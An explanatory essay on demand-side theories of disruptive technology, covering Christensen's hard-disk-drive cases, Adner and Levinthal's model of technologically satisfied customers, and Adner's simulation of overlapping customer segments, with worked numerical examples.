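# Demand-side models of technological disruption, and whether demand for AI capability saturates

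## How can a worse technology win, and why look to customers for the answer?

A disruptive technology is one that takes the mainstream market despite being worse at what mainstream customers value most. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School made the idea famous in the 1990s, and it has since spread to fields including marketing, sociology, health care and tourism management, according to a review of 149 documents (Konno, 2026). Christensen focused on firms, asking why well-run companies lose to newcomers with poorer products. Demand-side models of disruption instead derive the outcome from how quickly customers stop being willing to pay more for a better product, and from how differently groups of customers judge the same product.

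### The 3.5-inch drive

The standard example is the hard disk drive. In the mid-1980s, desktop computers usually had 5.25-inch hard disks. Within a few years, desktop makers had switched to 3.5-inch drives. The new drives held less and cost more per megabyte, so they were worse by the criteria that desktop makers themselves asked suppliers about.

Seagate Technology, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, anticipated the smaller 3.5-inch drive but decided not to pursue it. This is surprising because Seagate had itself grown by selling a small drive. Its first 5.25-inch model, with 5 MB, set the standard for personal computers, according to the Computer History Museum's entry for 1980. According to *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997), Seagate's engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes by early 1985. The marketing staff showed them to existing customers, including IBM, who showed little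 interest. These customers wanted 40 and 60 MB for their next machines, and the prototype held 20 MB at a higher cost. Seagate's executives cancelled the project because they reasoned that the same engineering effort would earn more if it went into 5.25-inch products.

Conner Peripherals, a spin-off from Seagate and its rival Miniscribe, found other buyers. It began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987 and had $113 million in revenue in its first year, nearly all of it from the computer maker Compaq, which had also invested $30 million in the firm. Most of the drives went into portable computers and compact desktops. These buyers accepted less capacity and a higher cost per megabyte in exchange for a lighter, tougher drive that used less power. The trade publication StorageNewsletter dates the first 3.5-inch drive, from the Scottish firm Rodime, to 1983 (Christensen says 1984), and notes that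 the format had sold poorly while manufacturers were thinking mainly about cost per megabyte.

Seagate finally began to ship 3.5-inch drives in 1988, the year their capacity reached what buyers of ordinary desktop computers wanted. As late as 1991, almost none of these drives had gone to makers of portable computers. Seagate was selling them to its existing desktop customers, and it shipped many of them in mounting frames so that they would fit bays made for 5.25-inch drives.

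### Christensen's account

Christensen began with a different explanation, that technology in this industry moved so fast that any firm that paused would fail. He tested this by assembling the specifications of every drive model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994, and found that it was wrong. Established firms led in every technology that gave their existing customers more of what they already wanted, however difficult or expensive it was. For instance, IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on thin-film recording heads. Of some sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried to start with such heads, and all four failed. Christensen calls these changes *sustaining*. The leaders fell to a different kind of change, smaller drives, which were fairly easy to engineer and which entrants built largely from off-the-shelf components.

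His figures for 1981 show how unpromising a small drive could look. An 8-inch drive, then the standard in minicomputers (computers between mainframes and desktops in size), held 60 MB and had an access time of 30 milliseconds. A 5.25-inch drive held 10 MB and had an access time of 160 milliseconds. The smaller drive cost $200 per megabyte, compared with $50 for the larger one. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21, and a whole drive cost $2,000 instead of $3,000. Minicomputer makers had no use for the smaller drive, but makers of the first desktop computers did.

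To explain how a product like that gets into the larger machines, Christensen compared two rates. For each class of computer, he measured the disk capacity that came with the median-priced machine, which he took as the capacity users demanded. For each size of drive, he measured the average capacity of new models.

| Drive and its home market | Yearly growth in capacity demanded | Yearly growth in capacity supplied |
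|---|---|---|
| 14-inch, mainframes | 15% | 22% |
| 8-inch, minicomputers | about 25% | over 40% |
| 5.25-inch, desktop computers | about 25% | about 50% |

In all three markets engineers added capacity faster than users found ways to fill it. The rest is arithmetic. Suppose that a market wants capacity *D*, that a drive from the market below offers only *S*, and that the two grow at yearly rates *d* and *s*. The drive then catches up after

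ln(*D*/*S*) / ln((1 + *s*)/(1 + *d*)) years.

In 1980 minicomputer makers wanted drives of at least 40 MB, and a 5.25-inch drive held at most 10 MB. With demand growing at 25 percent a year and supply at 50 percent, the fourfold gap closes in a little under eight years, even though the minicomputer makers keep wanting more capacity.

Christensen calls performance beyond what customers in a segment can use *performance oversupply*. In chapter nine of the book, *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, he presents oversupply as the opening that lets a disruptive technology into established markets "from below". The basis of competition in the established market also changes. *Patterns in the evolution of product competition* (Christensen, 1997) argues that once several competitors offer products that are convenient enough, they start competing on price.

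The incumbents were able to build the small drives first but did not. When makers of 14-inch drives brought out 8-inch models in 1981, these performed almost exactly as well as the entrants' models. But only a third of the 14-inch makers ever did so, about two years late, and none of them survived in the industry. Christensen attributes the delay to their customers. Mainframe makers asked their suppliers for more capacity at a lower cost per megabyte, and the suppliers provided it. His 1993 article *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* had already concluded that close attention to leading customers made the drive makers ignore one emerging group of buyers after another.

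One episode in which the incumbent won supports him particularly well. The step from 3.5-inch to 2.5-inch drives again reduced both size and capacity, and an entrant, Prairietek, took it first, in 1989. Conner, an incumbent, announced its own 2.5-inch drive in early 1990 and had 95 percent of the market by the end of the year. Prairietek went bankrupt in 1991. Conner's existing customers made laptops and were moving on to notebooks, so they were already asking for this drive. It is hard to explain on engineering grounds why one reduction in size ruined the incumbents and the next did them no harm. The difference was in who the customers were, which is a good reason to look to them for the explanation.

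The history is in some dispute. *The innovator's dilemma?*, a thesis at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, went back to Christensen's data source for 1986 to 1988 and concluded that the figures do not support his model.

### The gap in the account

Even if Christensen has the facts right, his explanation is incomplete at the decisive step, where desktop customers switch. The strategy scholar Ron Adner pointed this out in 2002.

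Performance oversupply explains why desktop users would accept a 3.5-inch drive once it held enough data, but not why they would prefer one. Laptop users valued its lower weight and power consumption. Desktop users had no evident reason to care about either, since their computers stay in one place and plug into the wall. If both drives hold enough and the smaller size is worth nothing to desktop users, one would expect them to stay with the familiar larger drive, which gives more megabytes for the money.

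A defender of Christensen could reply that some desktop buyers did care about size, since Conner sold drives for small-footprint desktop models from the start, and that a tougher drive is also useful in a desktop. This accounts for part of the market, but it is a poor explanation for Seagate's mounting frames, which let manufacturers fit 3.5-inch drives into 5.25-inch bays. A manufacturer that used one was buying the drive for some reason other than its small size.

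Adner's other complaint concerns prediction. Plenty of products are worse than the market leader on the usual measures and appeal to a few customers with unusual needs. Most people would call them niche products, and many never become anything more. Christensen's account offers no way to pick out in advance the few that will go on to take the mainstream. His own treatment of the 1.8-inch drive shows the difficulty. He classed it as disruptive on the strength of its first years, when entrants held 98 percent of sales and the largest market was portable heart monitors. That description would fit equally well a drive that stayed in heart monitors for good. (The rates in the table help somewhat, since they show roughly when a product will be good enough for the next market. But being good enough is a condition for the sale and does not bring it about.)

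In a similar critique of the theory, Danneels asked whether a technology becomes disruptive only once it has displaced another, or earlier. He also asked whether disruptiveness is a property of the technology at all. Christensen himself had held that the internet was disruptive to department stores and full-service brokers but sustaining to catalogue retailers and discount brokers. In 2026, Konno still listed limited predictive power and conceptual ambiguity among the criticisms of the theory.

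### The economic terms

A few terms from economics make it possible to say what a better account would have to contain.

A *market segment* is a group of customers who trade off a product's attributes in the same way. A laptop maker may well accept 10 MB less capacity for a drive that weighs half as much, while a desktop maker will refuse that trade. The laptop maker and the desktop maker belong to different segments even if they are divisions of one company. Two laptop makers on different continents may belong to the same segment.

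*Willingness to pay* is the highest price at which a customer would still buy a product. A bookkeeper who would pay up to $500 for a drive comes out $150 ahead if it sells for $350. Between two drives, she chooses the one that leaves her further ahead, which may not be the one she is willing to pay more for.

Economists call the benefit that a customer gets from a product its *utility*, and the benefit that one further unit adds its *marginal utility*. The bookkeeper would pay $300 for her first 20 MB, which hold her accounts program and the current year's books. She would pay $150 for the next 20 MB, which hold last year's books, and $50 for a third 20 MB, which would hold records she hardly ever opens. Together these amounts make up the $500 she is willing to pay. Each further unit of performance is worth less to the customer than the one before, a pattern called the *diminishing marginal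 utility of performance*. In *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, Adner and Levinthal (2001) built this assumption into a computer simulation of innovation and drew attention to how "technologically satisfied" consumers influence what firms choose to improve.

Diminishing marginal utility differs from performance oversupply, which suggests a ceiling above which more performance is worth nothing. Under diminishing marginal utility, the bookkeeper always prefers the larger drive, but each equal increase in capacity is worth less to her than the last. This assumption is more useful for a formal model because we can calculate how much she would pay for any improvement, however small, and compare that with what it costs her.

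The last distinction is whether customers agree on which product is better. Two products differ *vertically* when all customers agree. If two drives differ only in capacity, one holding 40 MB and the other 20 MB, everybody takes the 40 MB drive at equal prices. Products differ *horizontally* when customers rank them differently at equal prices. Given a light 20 MB drive and a heavy 40 MB drive, the laptop maker is right to take the light one and the desktop maker is right to take the heavy one.

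Disruption seems to need both kinds of difference. An inferior product needs the horizontal kind to find first customers who will buy it while it improves, and the vertical kind for that improvement to attract anyone else. *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition* (Adner and Zemsky, 2005) therefore includes both in a single model.

Conner's early sales are easy to explain in these terms because laptop makers ranked the drives differently from desktop makers, which gave Conner a segment of its own. Its later sales to desktop makers are harder to explain. Why would a customer choose a worse product when a better one is still available and the worse one's special merits are of no use to that customer? Disruption also depends on the seller, so why would a firm with its own segment go after another firm's customers?

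## Why would a satisfied customer choose the worse product?

A customer who already has all the performance she needs may choose the worse product because it costs less. This is how Adner explains why desktop buyers chose the small drive, even though it cost more per megabyte. He is referring to the *unit price*, the price of one whole product, which he expects to matter more as products outgrow what the customer needs.

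### Adner's customer

Adner and Levinthal described this customer in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, a year before Adner based his account of disruption on her. She has two thresholds. The *functional threshold* is the minimum performance she will accept, even if the product is free. A machinist who drills high-precision parts, for example, cannot use a press with loose tolerances. The *net utility threshold* sets the highest price, *P*₀, that she would pay for a product that only just meets her functional threshold. Two customers with the same functional threshold can have quite different values of *P*₀. A skilled programmer gets more out of a given computer than a novice does, and a firm that already owns a passable substitute gains only the new product's advantage over it.

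Treating the thresholds separately allows for customers who are easy to please but willing to pay well. The early buyers of xerographic copiers, for example, were firms that made master plates for offset printing. They could fit the machine into a specialised routine, so they tolerated complexity and unreliability that ordinary offices would not accept until much later.

Above the functional threshold, the customer's benefit *B* is the product's performance minus her threshold, plus 1. (The added 1 is bookkeeping, so that *B* equals 1 for a product exactly at the threshold.) Her utility from a product at price *P* is

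*U* = *B*^α × (1/*P*)^(1−α)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to performance as against price. She buys only if this is at least as good as a barely adequate product at price *P*₀. If we set the two equal and solve for the price, we get her willingness to pay:

*P*₀ × *B*^(α/(1−α))

When α is below 0.5, the exponent is below 1 and the curve is concave, so marginal utility diminishes. Adner and Levinthal set α at 0.2 in the runs they published, which makes the exponent one quarter. A customer with a *P*₀ of $100 would then pay $200 when *B* is 16 and $300 when *B* is 81. The first extra $100 takes 15 more points of performance, and the second takes another 65.

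### How large a discount does the worse product need?

Suppose her functional threshold is 10, the incumbent's product performs at 25, and an entrant's performs at 13. The figures that follow come from the formula with α = 0.2, not from data.

*B* is 16 for the incumbent's product and 4 for the entrant's, so she would pay up to $200 for the first and $141 for the second. She chooses the product with the higher *U*, which in this model is the one with the higher ratio of willingness to pay to price. She therefore switches to the entrant's product once its unit price is 29 percent lower. If the incumbent charges $180, the entrant has to charge less than about $127. Just below that price, she prefers the entrant's product even though she pays about $32 per unit of *B*, 2.8 times the $11 she would pay with the incumbent's.

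If both products now gain 20 points, the entrant remains 12 points behind, but *B* is 36 for the incumbent and 24 for the entrant. She would pay $245 for the incumbent's product and $221 for the entrant's, so a discount of about 10 percent is enough for her to choose the entrant. She would switch even though the entrant's product offers her nothing that the incumbent's lacks, because both products have moved further from the point where performance was scarce.

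The standard economic model of quality, which goes back to Mussa and Rosen (1978), explains well why some people buy cheap products and others expensive ones, but not why a customer would switch while the quality gap between two products stays the same. In this model, willingness to pay rises linearly with quality, and customers differ in how steeply it rises (Sibly 2008). A customer who values each point of quality at $5 will always pay up to $60 more for a product that is 12 points better, whether the two perform at 25 and 13 or at 45 and 33. An entrant that only keeps pace with the incumbent therefore never gets closer to winning her.

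Adner divides the customer's history into three stages. While products fall short of her functional threshold, she looks only at performance. Once they pass it, she weighs price against performance, and when they are far beyond it, she chooses mainly by unit price. In the formula, the change between the last two stages is gradual. With a threshold of 10 and a product at 12 points, a 1 percent improvement in performance makes the product worth about 1 percent more to her, so she is effectively comparing prices per unit of performance. At 25 points the same improvement adds about 0.4 percent, and at 45 points about 0.3 percent.

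The drives of 1981 illustrate the first stage. The 5.25-inch drive had a larger unit-price discount than the entrant needs in the example, but the discount was useless to minicomputer makers because the drive's capacity was below their functional threshold. The discount could start to matter only once the drive passed that threshold. The model also implies that if desktop makers did not care about size or weight, the later 3.5-inch drive must have had a lower unit price when they switched to it. One could check this against price lists.

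### Why suppliers improve products past the point of need

The discussion so far doesn't explain why firms would keep improving performance if customers pay so little for further gains. Adner and Levinthal built their simulation to study this. It has two firms that start with identical products, and no disruptive entrant.

The simulation has a hundred customers, each with a random functional threshold between 1 and 20 and a random *P*₀ between 1 and 7. In each of a hundred periods, every customer considers buying one unit. Firms can innovate in two ways. A *product innovation* adds 1 point of performance and raises the cost of making each unit by 0.2. A *process innovation* cuts that cost by 5 percent without changing performance. Each period, a firm chooses one of these, a mixture of the two, or no innovation, depending on which it expects to bring the most profit in the next period if its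 rival makes no change. It can foresee how customers will react to only one step of development. In the published runs, the firms charge 20 percent above cost. The pattern was the same when they set the most profitable price instead, and across fifty different random populations.

When the product starts out crude, with a performance of 2 and a cost of 4, the firms begin with product innovation. Most customers cannot use the product at all, and each added point of performance brings in people with higher thresholds. The price rises, and some early buyers drop out. By period 12, enough people find the product adequate but too expensive that cutting costs is more profitable than improving performance, and the price falls until period 33. After that, performance climbs steadily while the price hardly moves. Adner and Levinthal call this last phase *demand maturity*.

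When a product starts out advanced but expensive, with a performance of 15 and a cost of 10, its firms cut costs from the beginning and reach demand maturity sooner, in period 23. Satellite navigation followed this pattern. The Global Positioning System was already precise enough for commercial use, but its price had to fall from the thousands of dollars that government agencies paid to about $500.

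Under Adner and Levinthal's own settings, a customer soon stops paying for improvement. One product innovation adds 0.2 to the cost and so 0.24 to the price. For a customer whose *P*₀ is 4, the first point above her threshold is worth 0.76. The sixth is worth 0.25, barely more than the price increase, and the seventh is worth 0.22, which is less than the increase. By then she is what they call "technologically satisfied".

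The firms keep improving the product because a satisfied customer still takes the better of two products at the same price. Each firm therefore expects to win customers from its rival by moving one step ahead. Neither can pass on much of the expense, since customers at the bottom of the market leave when the price goes up, so the firms use savings from process innovation to offset the cost of product innovation. At a unit cost of 4, for example, one process innovation saves 0.2, the same amount that one product innovation adds, so a firm that alternates between them can improve its product indefinitely at a constant price. Customers end up with what the paper calls "luxurious bargains", more performance than they would have paid for separately.

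Adner and Levinthal point to personal computers, whose average price stayed at about $2,000 between 1992 and 1996 while computing power more than quadrupled. This pattern fits their model, but it also helped prompt them to build it. Two decades later, *Technology cycles in the computer peripherals sector* (Olbina, 2021) still described the theory as empirically untested.

When the simulation is run with a single firm, the monopolist improves its product for a while, since some customers will pay for the improvements, but in the published run it stops innovating altogether in period 50. No rival can take its customers, and further improvement would attract no new buyers and bring in little more money from existing ones.

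This monopoly result is much less secure than the result for two firms. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated a model of the market for computer processors from quarterly data for 1993 to 2004, when Intel and its smaller rival AMD together had 95 percent of sales. When they removed AMD from the model, Intel improved its chips 4.2 percent faster but charged about 50 percent more, and consumers were worse off by $12 billion a year.

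The two models reach different results because a processor does not wear out. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel had to compete with the chips it had already sold, and a monopolist that stopped improving them would have had few people left to sell to. In Adner and Levinthal's model, customers return to the market every period as if they owned nothing, so a monopolist can keep selling them the same product. When Goettler and Gordon made the firms in their model ignore how current prices affect future demand, the ranking reversed and the two firms together innovated slightly more than the monopolist. They also found that a monopolist would innovate less if first-time buyers arrived fast enough. A monopolist therefore has a reason to keep improving a durable product, but it may well stop improving one that customers use up or rent.

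Some evidence also supports Adner and Levinthal. In *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption*, Copeland and Shapiro (2010) found that makers of IBM-compatible computers, who competed with one another, adopted new technology more often and replaced their models sooner than Apple, which had no competitors on its own platform. Apple differed from these firms in other ways too, so the comparison cannot establish that competition was the cause. But an account of disruption requires only that competing firms keep improving a product after customers have stopped paying for the improvements.

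Adner and Levinthal argue that neither firm instead offers an adequate product at a much lower price because, beyond a certain point, a price cut attracts few new buyers and loses revenue on every customer who would have paid the old price. This reasoning holds for a firm that already has those customers but not for a newcomer, and the simulation has no newcomers. Personal computers did eventually become much cheaper. Machines under $1,000 appeared in 1997. Their buyers were largely people who wanted a second computer or had not been able to afford a first, and who mainly used the machine for the internet, which needed less computing power. As these computers improved, they began to replace more expensive ones. Adner and Levinthal mention this but do not model it.

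### How much depends on the shape of the curve?

The formula assumes α is below 0.5. Adner and Levinthal varied it only between 0 and 0.5 and found the same pattern throughout. The table repeats the earlier example, with *P*₀ at $100, for three values of α. In each case the products' performance starts at 25 and 13 and rises to 45 and 33.

| α | Extra she would pay for the better product | Discount the entrant needs |
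|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $59, then $24 | 29%, then 10% |
| 0.5 | $1,200, then $1,200 | 75%, then 33% |
| 0.6 | $5,600, then about $9,800 | 88%, then 46% |

In the middle column, where α is 0.5, willingness to pay rises linearly with quality, as in Mussa and Rosen's model, so the 12-point gap is worth the same amount in dollars as both products improve. When α is above 0.5, the gap becomes more valuable as they improve.

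But the discount in the last column shrinks in every row, because Adner's customer divides value by price. Most economic models, and the bookkeeper in the earlier example, subtract price from value. Adner and Levinthal describe their utility function as a transformation of the standard one, and it takes the same form once value and price are in logarithms. Still, dividing can give strange results. A customer who divides would prefer a $1 trinket she values at $3 to a $100 computer she values at $200. For two similar products at similar prices, the two rules will usually agree as long as α is below 0.5. Above 0.5 they give different answers, and a customer who subtracts becomes steadily harder for the entrant to win. Subtraction seems the more sensible assumption for most buyers, so the argument depends on the concave curve.

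Flat prices also require an α below 0.5. At 0.5 or more, each further point is worth at least *P*₀ to every customer in the simulation, and *P*₀ is never less than 1, while a point adds only 0.24 to the price. No customer would ever become technologically satisfied, so firms could go on charging for each improvement.

The example also has both products gaining the same number of points, whereas technologies such as disk drives and processors tend to improve by percentages. If the two products start at 25 and 13 and improve at the same yearly rate, the discount the entrant needs falls from 29 percent to about 15 percent and stays there, because the better product's lead in points grows at that rate too. The discount falls further only if the entrant improves at a faster rate than the incumbent, as Christensen's 5.25-inch drives did.

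In Goettler and Gordon's model, a consumer's utility depends on the logarithm of a chip's quality, so consumers care about percentage improvements. Goettler and Gordon estimate that a chip that is 20 percent faster is worth $51 more to someone who will use it for four years, however fast chips have already become. The utility curve is concave here too, but it flattens too slowly for a rival with a constant percentage lag to get any closer to winning this buyer.

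A discount may also have to make up for things other than performance, such as brand. Goettler and Gordon estimate that consumers would pay $194 more for an Intel chip than for an equally good one from AMD. They need a figure that large to explain why AMD's share never rose above 22 percent, even when its chips were faster. Adner's formula has no term for brand. Brand loyalty may fade, however. *The Technological Conundrum*, a study of how buyers' preferences among computer brands changed over time, describes a market that began with strong brand differences and became increasingly commoditised as the technology advanced.

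The functional threshold may also move. Adner and Levinthal hold it constant, but they name the personal computer as the clearest exception, since new software such as Windows 95 kept raising the power that a computer needed. Suppose the customer's threshold rises from 10 to 30 while the two products improve to 45 and 33. *B* is then 16 and 4, as at the beginning, and the entrant again needs a 29 percent discount. If the threshold rises to 34, the entrant's product is useless to the customer at any price. Adner and Levinthal observe that firms that can raise their customers' requirements can delay the point at which those customers are satisfied.

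A customer may also have a second use for the product, with a higher threshold. Adner's later paper, *A Demand-Based Perspective on Technology Life Cycles* (2004), describes demand as an S curve, on which improvements first become more valuable and then less so. A second use can start such a curve again. Suppose the customer has a second task that requires 40 points, one product can serve both tasks, and she would again pay $100 for a product that just meets the requirement. With the products at 45 and 33 points, only the incumbent's can do the second task. She would pay $401 for it and $221 for the entrant's, so the entrant needs a discount of 45 percent, compared with 10 percent for the first task alone. Once both products have gained another 20 points, each can do both tasks and the discount falls back to about 10 percent. A second threshold therefore delays the switch but does not prevent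 it, unless the customer has so many tasks that there is always another threshold to reach.

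## How do overlap and asymmetry between customer groups decide who invades whom?

A firm can take over another firm's customers when the improvements it makes for its own customers also suit the other firm's, but not the other way around. Makers of portable computers wanted disk drives that were small and light but still held plenty of data. Their suppliers therefore kept adding capacity, which desktop makers wanted too. Suppliers to desktop makers had no comparable reason to make drives smaller, so their drives were still unusable in laptops when portable drives had become good enough for desktops.

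Adner formalised this idea in *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002), where he also criticised Christensen's account. As in the previous section, each customer has a functional threshold and a willingness to pay that levels off. But customers now care about two attributes of the product, and they fall into two segments that weigh those attributes differently.

### How two segments judge the same product

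Suppose a drive has *x* points of capacity and *y* points of portability. A customer combines them into a single score,

*x*^γ × *y*^(1−γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on the first attribute. Customers in the same segment share the same γ, though their functional thresholds differ. The score takes the place of performance in the earlier formula.

A drive with 16 points of capacity and 4 of portability scores about 14 with a desktop maker whose weight on capacity (γ) is 0.9, and 8 with a laptop maker whose γ is 0.5. A drive with 10 points of each scores 10 with both, so at equal prices the desktop maker buys the first drive and the laptop maker buys the second. A product with equal amounts of both attributes gets the same score from every customer, whatever their weights.

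Adner calls the direction in which a segment wants products to develop its *value trajectory*. He draws it as a line from the origin at an angle of 90° × (1 − γ), on a graph with the first attribute on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. The desktop maker's line rises at only 9° because she wants nearly all progress to go into capacity, while the laptop maker's line rises at 45°.

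Two numbers describe how the trajectories of segments A and B relate. *Preference overlap* is how far an improvement that one segment values is also valuable to the other:

1 − |γ_A − γ_B|

It equals 1 if the segments have the same weights and 0 if each cares only about the attribute that the other ignores. But overlap has no direction, so it cannot tell us which firm will do the invading. For that Adner uses *preference symmetry*:

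|0.5 − γ_A| − |0.5 − γ_B|

Each half of this expression measures how one-sided a segment is, meaning how far its weights are from an even split. Despite its name, symmetry is zero when the relationship is symmetrical. It is positive when A is more one-sided than B, in which case progress made for B serves A better than progress made for A serves B. The desktop and laptop makers, at 0.9 and 0.5, have an overlap of 0.6 and a symmetry of 0.4.

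These measures offer a way to tell a future disruptor from a product that will stay in its niche, which Christensen's account lacked. For the 1.8-inch drive, the answer would depend partly on how much the makers of portable heart monitors cared about capacity. If they cared about it a lot, their supplier would be improving the drive in a way that computer makers also valued. If they cared only about size, selling to them would do little to prepare the drive for any other market.

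### The simulation

Adner simulated the model instead of solving it algebraically. The simulation has 250 customers, divided between two segments, with functional thresholds from 5 to 25. Each of the two firms has one segment as its home market.

In each period, each firm makes one product or process innovation. As in Adner and Levinthal's simulation, it looks only one step ahead, so neither firm plans an invasion or prepares for one. Each customer then compares the two products at their current prices and buys the one that gives her more utility, or neither if both fall short. The firms start the next period from their new positions.

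Adner reported three runs, which differ in the segments' weights. The two columns of percentages below show each segment's score for the other firm's product as a share of its score for its home product. We calculated these percentages, which Adner did not report, from the score formula, assuming that both firms have travelled the same distance along their home segments' value trajectories.

| Weights of A and B | Overlap | Symmetry | A's score for B's product | B's score for A's product | Outcome |
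|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 23% | 23% | Isolation |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 94% | 94% | Convergence |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 86% | 56% | Disruption |

In *isolation*, each firm keeps its own segment throughout. B's product must advance 27 points along its trajectory before even the least demanding customer in segment A, with a threshold of 5, can use it. A's product, after advancing equally far, already scores 22 with her. Further progress does little to close the gap, because the ratio between the two scores stays the same. If α is 0.2, as in the previous section, the discount B would need to win her over never falls below about 31 percent.

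In *convergence*, both firms end up competing in both segments, and neither has an advantage over the other. Each product scores almost as well in the other firm's segment as in its own, and in the long run a discount of less than 2 percent is enough to make a customer switch.

In *disruption*, one firm takes the other's segment and keeps its own. An earlier working paper, *A Demand-based View of Technology Competition*, describes the same three outcomes under slightly different names. It calls disruption "displacement" and stresses the role of price in causing it.

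The invader in Adner's run is firm B, whose home customers weigh the two attributes equally. Suppose both firms have travelled 40 points. B's product then has about 28 points of each attribute, so every customer in either segment scores it at 28. A's product has nearly 40 points of the first attribute but only about 6 of the second, so A's customers score it at 33 and B's customers score it at 16. If thresholds are spread evenly, nearly half of B's customers cannot use A's product at any price, while all of A's customers can use B's.

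The asymmetry also appears in prices. In the long run, firm B needs a discount of about 4 percent to win a customer from firm A, while firm A needs about 14 percent to win one from firm B. A price cut is therefore worth more to firm B, since it attracts customers in two segments.

### From first use to first sale

In the disruption run, B's product becomes usable to some of A's customers in period 6, but none of them buys it until period 23. It doesn't offer them more performance for the money than A's product until period 74.

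Between periods 6 and 23, B's product meets the thresholds of some of A's customers, but they still prefer A's product because the difference in performance matters a lot to them so close to their thresholds. As both products improve, B eventually wins the customers with the lowest thresholds because its unit price is lower.

For the next 51 periods, some of firm A's customers buy a product that costs more per unit of performance than firm A's. Desktop makers did the same when they bought the 3.5-inch drive. Adner's simulation reproduces this behavior without assuming that desktop makers had a hidden preference for small drives or that Seagate's managers made a mistake.

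The run also shows that the industry's usual measure, price per unit of performance, could be misleading. A manager at firm A who watched only that measure would have seen no reason to worry for 73 periods, but by then firm B had been selling to her customers for 50 periods.

### Why the invaded firm moves upmarket

Once firm B sells in segment A, firm A moves towards the top of its own market, where customers have the highest thresholds, rather than competing for every customer.

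Customers who need the least switch first. Suppose again that both firms have travelled 40 points, so that A's customers give A's product a score of 33 and B's a score of 28. A customer with a threshold of 5 will switch for a discount of about 4 percent. A customer with a threshold of 25 needs about 17 percent, because B's product is only just adequate for her work. At a discount of 10 percent, firm B would win the customers with thresholds below 21, who make up roughly three quarters of the segment.

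The customers who stay are also those who still care about performance. One more point of performance raises what the most demanding customer would pay by 2.7 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for the least demanding. As firm A loses its less demanding customers, product innovation becomes more attractive relative to a price cut, because its average remaining customer will pay more for an improvement. If the improvement raises the price, a few more of the less demanding customers leave, which makes product innovation even more attractive relative to a price cut.

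Firm A also has an advantage in performance, but not in price. Each step it takes along its home trajectory raises its own customers' score for its product more than an equal step by firm B raises theirs. In a price war, however, firm B can win customers in both segments with the same price cut, while firm A can hope to win them in only one.

So the retreat is a sensible response to firm A's remaining customers, at least for a firm that looks one step ahead. Adner and Snow (2010), in *Old technology responses to new technology threats*, distinguish such retreats from "racing" strategies, in which a firm tries to hold off a new technology by getting more performance out of the old one. They treat staying with the old technology as a choice managers can make rationally and in good time, whereas others have seen it as a sign of failure. The firms in Adner's simulation cannot consider whether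 firm A would have done better over a hundred periods by cutting its price early.

### How strong is the asymmetry?

The figures of 86 and 56 percent depend on the angle at which Adner draws the value trajectories. His simple rule does not give the direction that serves a segment best. A firm that can move a fixed distance on the graph in any direction gets the highest score from its customers by choosing *x* and *y* in the ratio √γ to √(1 − γ). The angle is still 45° for a weight of 0.5, but for a weight of 0.9 it is 18°, twice Adner's figure.

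Firm A's best product therefore contains more of the second attribute than Adner's rule gives it, because a multiplied score drops sharply when any attribute is very low. This makes the product much more useful to segment B. The table compares the two rules for weights of 0.9 and 0.5, and adds a third case in which customers add the weighted attributes instead of multiplying them. All the figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from Adner's runs. The discounts are again the long-run ones.

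| How customers combine the attributes | Direction of progress | A's score for B's product | B's score for A's product | Discount firm B needs in A | Discount firm A needs in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Adner's angle | 86% | 56% | 4% | 14% |
| Multiply | Best for the home segment | 83% | 77% | 4% | 6% |
| Add | Best for the home segment | 78% | 78% | 6% | 6% |

With the best direction, the asymmetry is much weaker. Firm B's edge in the discount it needs is two percentage points instead of ten. When customers add, the asymmetry disappears for any pair of weights. Each segment then gets the same share of its home score from the other's product. That share is the cosine of the angle between the two trajectories.

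The argument for asymmetry thus depends on whether a surplus of one attribute can make up for a shortage of the other. A one-sided product has little disadvantage if it can, but a severe one if customers in the balanced segment need both attributes at once. The laptop maker plainly needs both, since no amount of capacity will help a drive that is too big for the case. A buyer of office chairs who likes both comfort and good looks may be more willing to trade one for the other. Anyone using Adner's measures for prediction would have to find out which kind of customer they are dealing with, because the weights alone do not show this.

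The two measures also miss some differences that the score formula produces. Weights of 1 and 0.6 give the same overlap and symmetry as weights of 0.9 and 0.5. But under Adner's rule, a firm serving a segment with a weight of 1 never adds any of the second attribute, so the other segment gives its product a score of zero. The same overlap and symmetry can therefore describe either a completely one-way relationship or a partly one-way one.

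The comparisons above also measure distance as if ten points of capacity and ten points of portability were equally hard to achieve. Real attributes have different units, such as megabytes and kilograms, and engineers may find one much easier to improve than another. If capacity had been easy to add and drives very hard to shrink, suppliers of portable drives would have fallen behind no matter how much their customers' preferences overlapped with those of desktop makers.

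### What three runs can establish

Adner's runs show that differences in demand are enough to produce all three outcomes. They do not show how much asymmetry contributes to disruption, because the disruption run differs from the other two in both overlap and symmetry. The isolation run has an overlap of 0.2 and the convergence run has 0.8, both with a symmetry of zero. The disruption run has an overlap of 0.6 and a symmetry of 0.4. The asymmetry could explain its result, as Adner argues, but so could the intermediate overlap.

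A run with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would help separate the two explanations. The overlap would again be 0.6, but the symmetry would be zero. On Adner's angle rule, each segment would give the other firm's product 76 percent of its home score, and each firm would need a long-run discount of 6 or 7 percent. If one firm still took over the other's segment, something other than asymmetry would have to be the cause. Asymmetry seems the likelier explanation, since it is hard to see why two equally placed firms would regularly end up as winner and loser. But this is an inference from the model's structure, and the three runs do not demonstrate it.

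The runs also do not show at what values of overlap and symmetry the outcome changes. A manager who estimates that two segments have an overlap of 0.5 and a symmetry of 0.2 cannot tell from them whether to expect isolation or disruption. Adner and Zemsky later derived conditions for disruption analytically, in a model with a different set-up.

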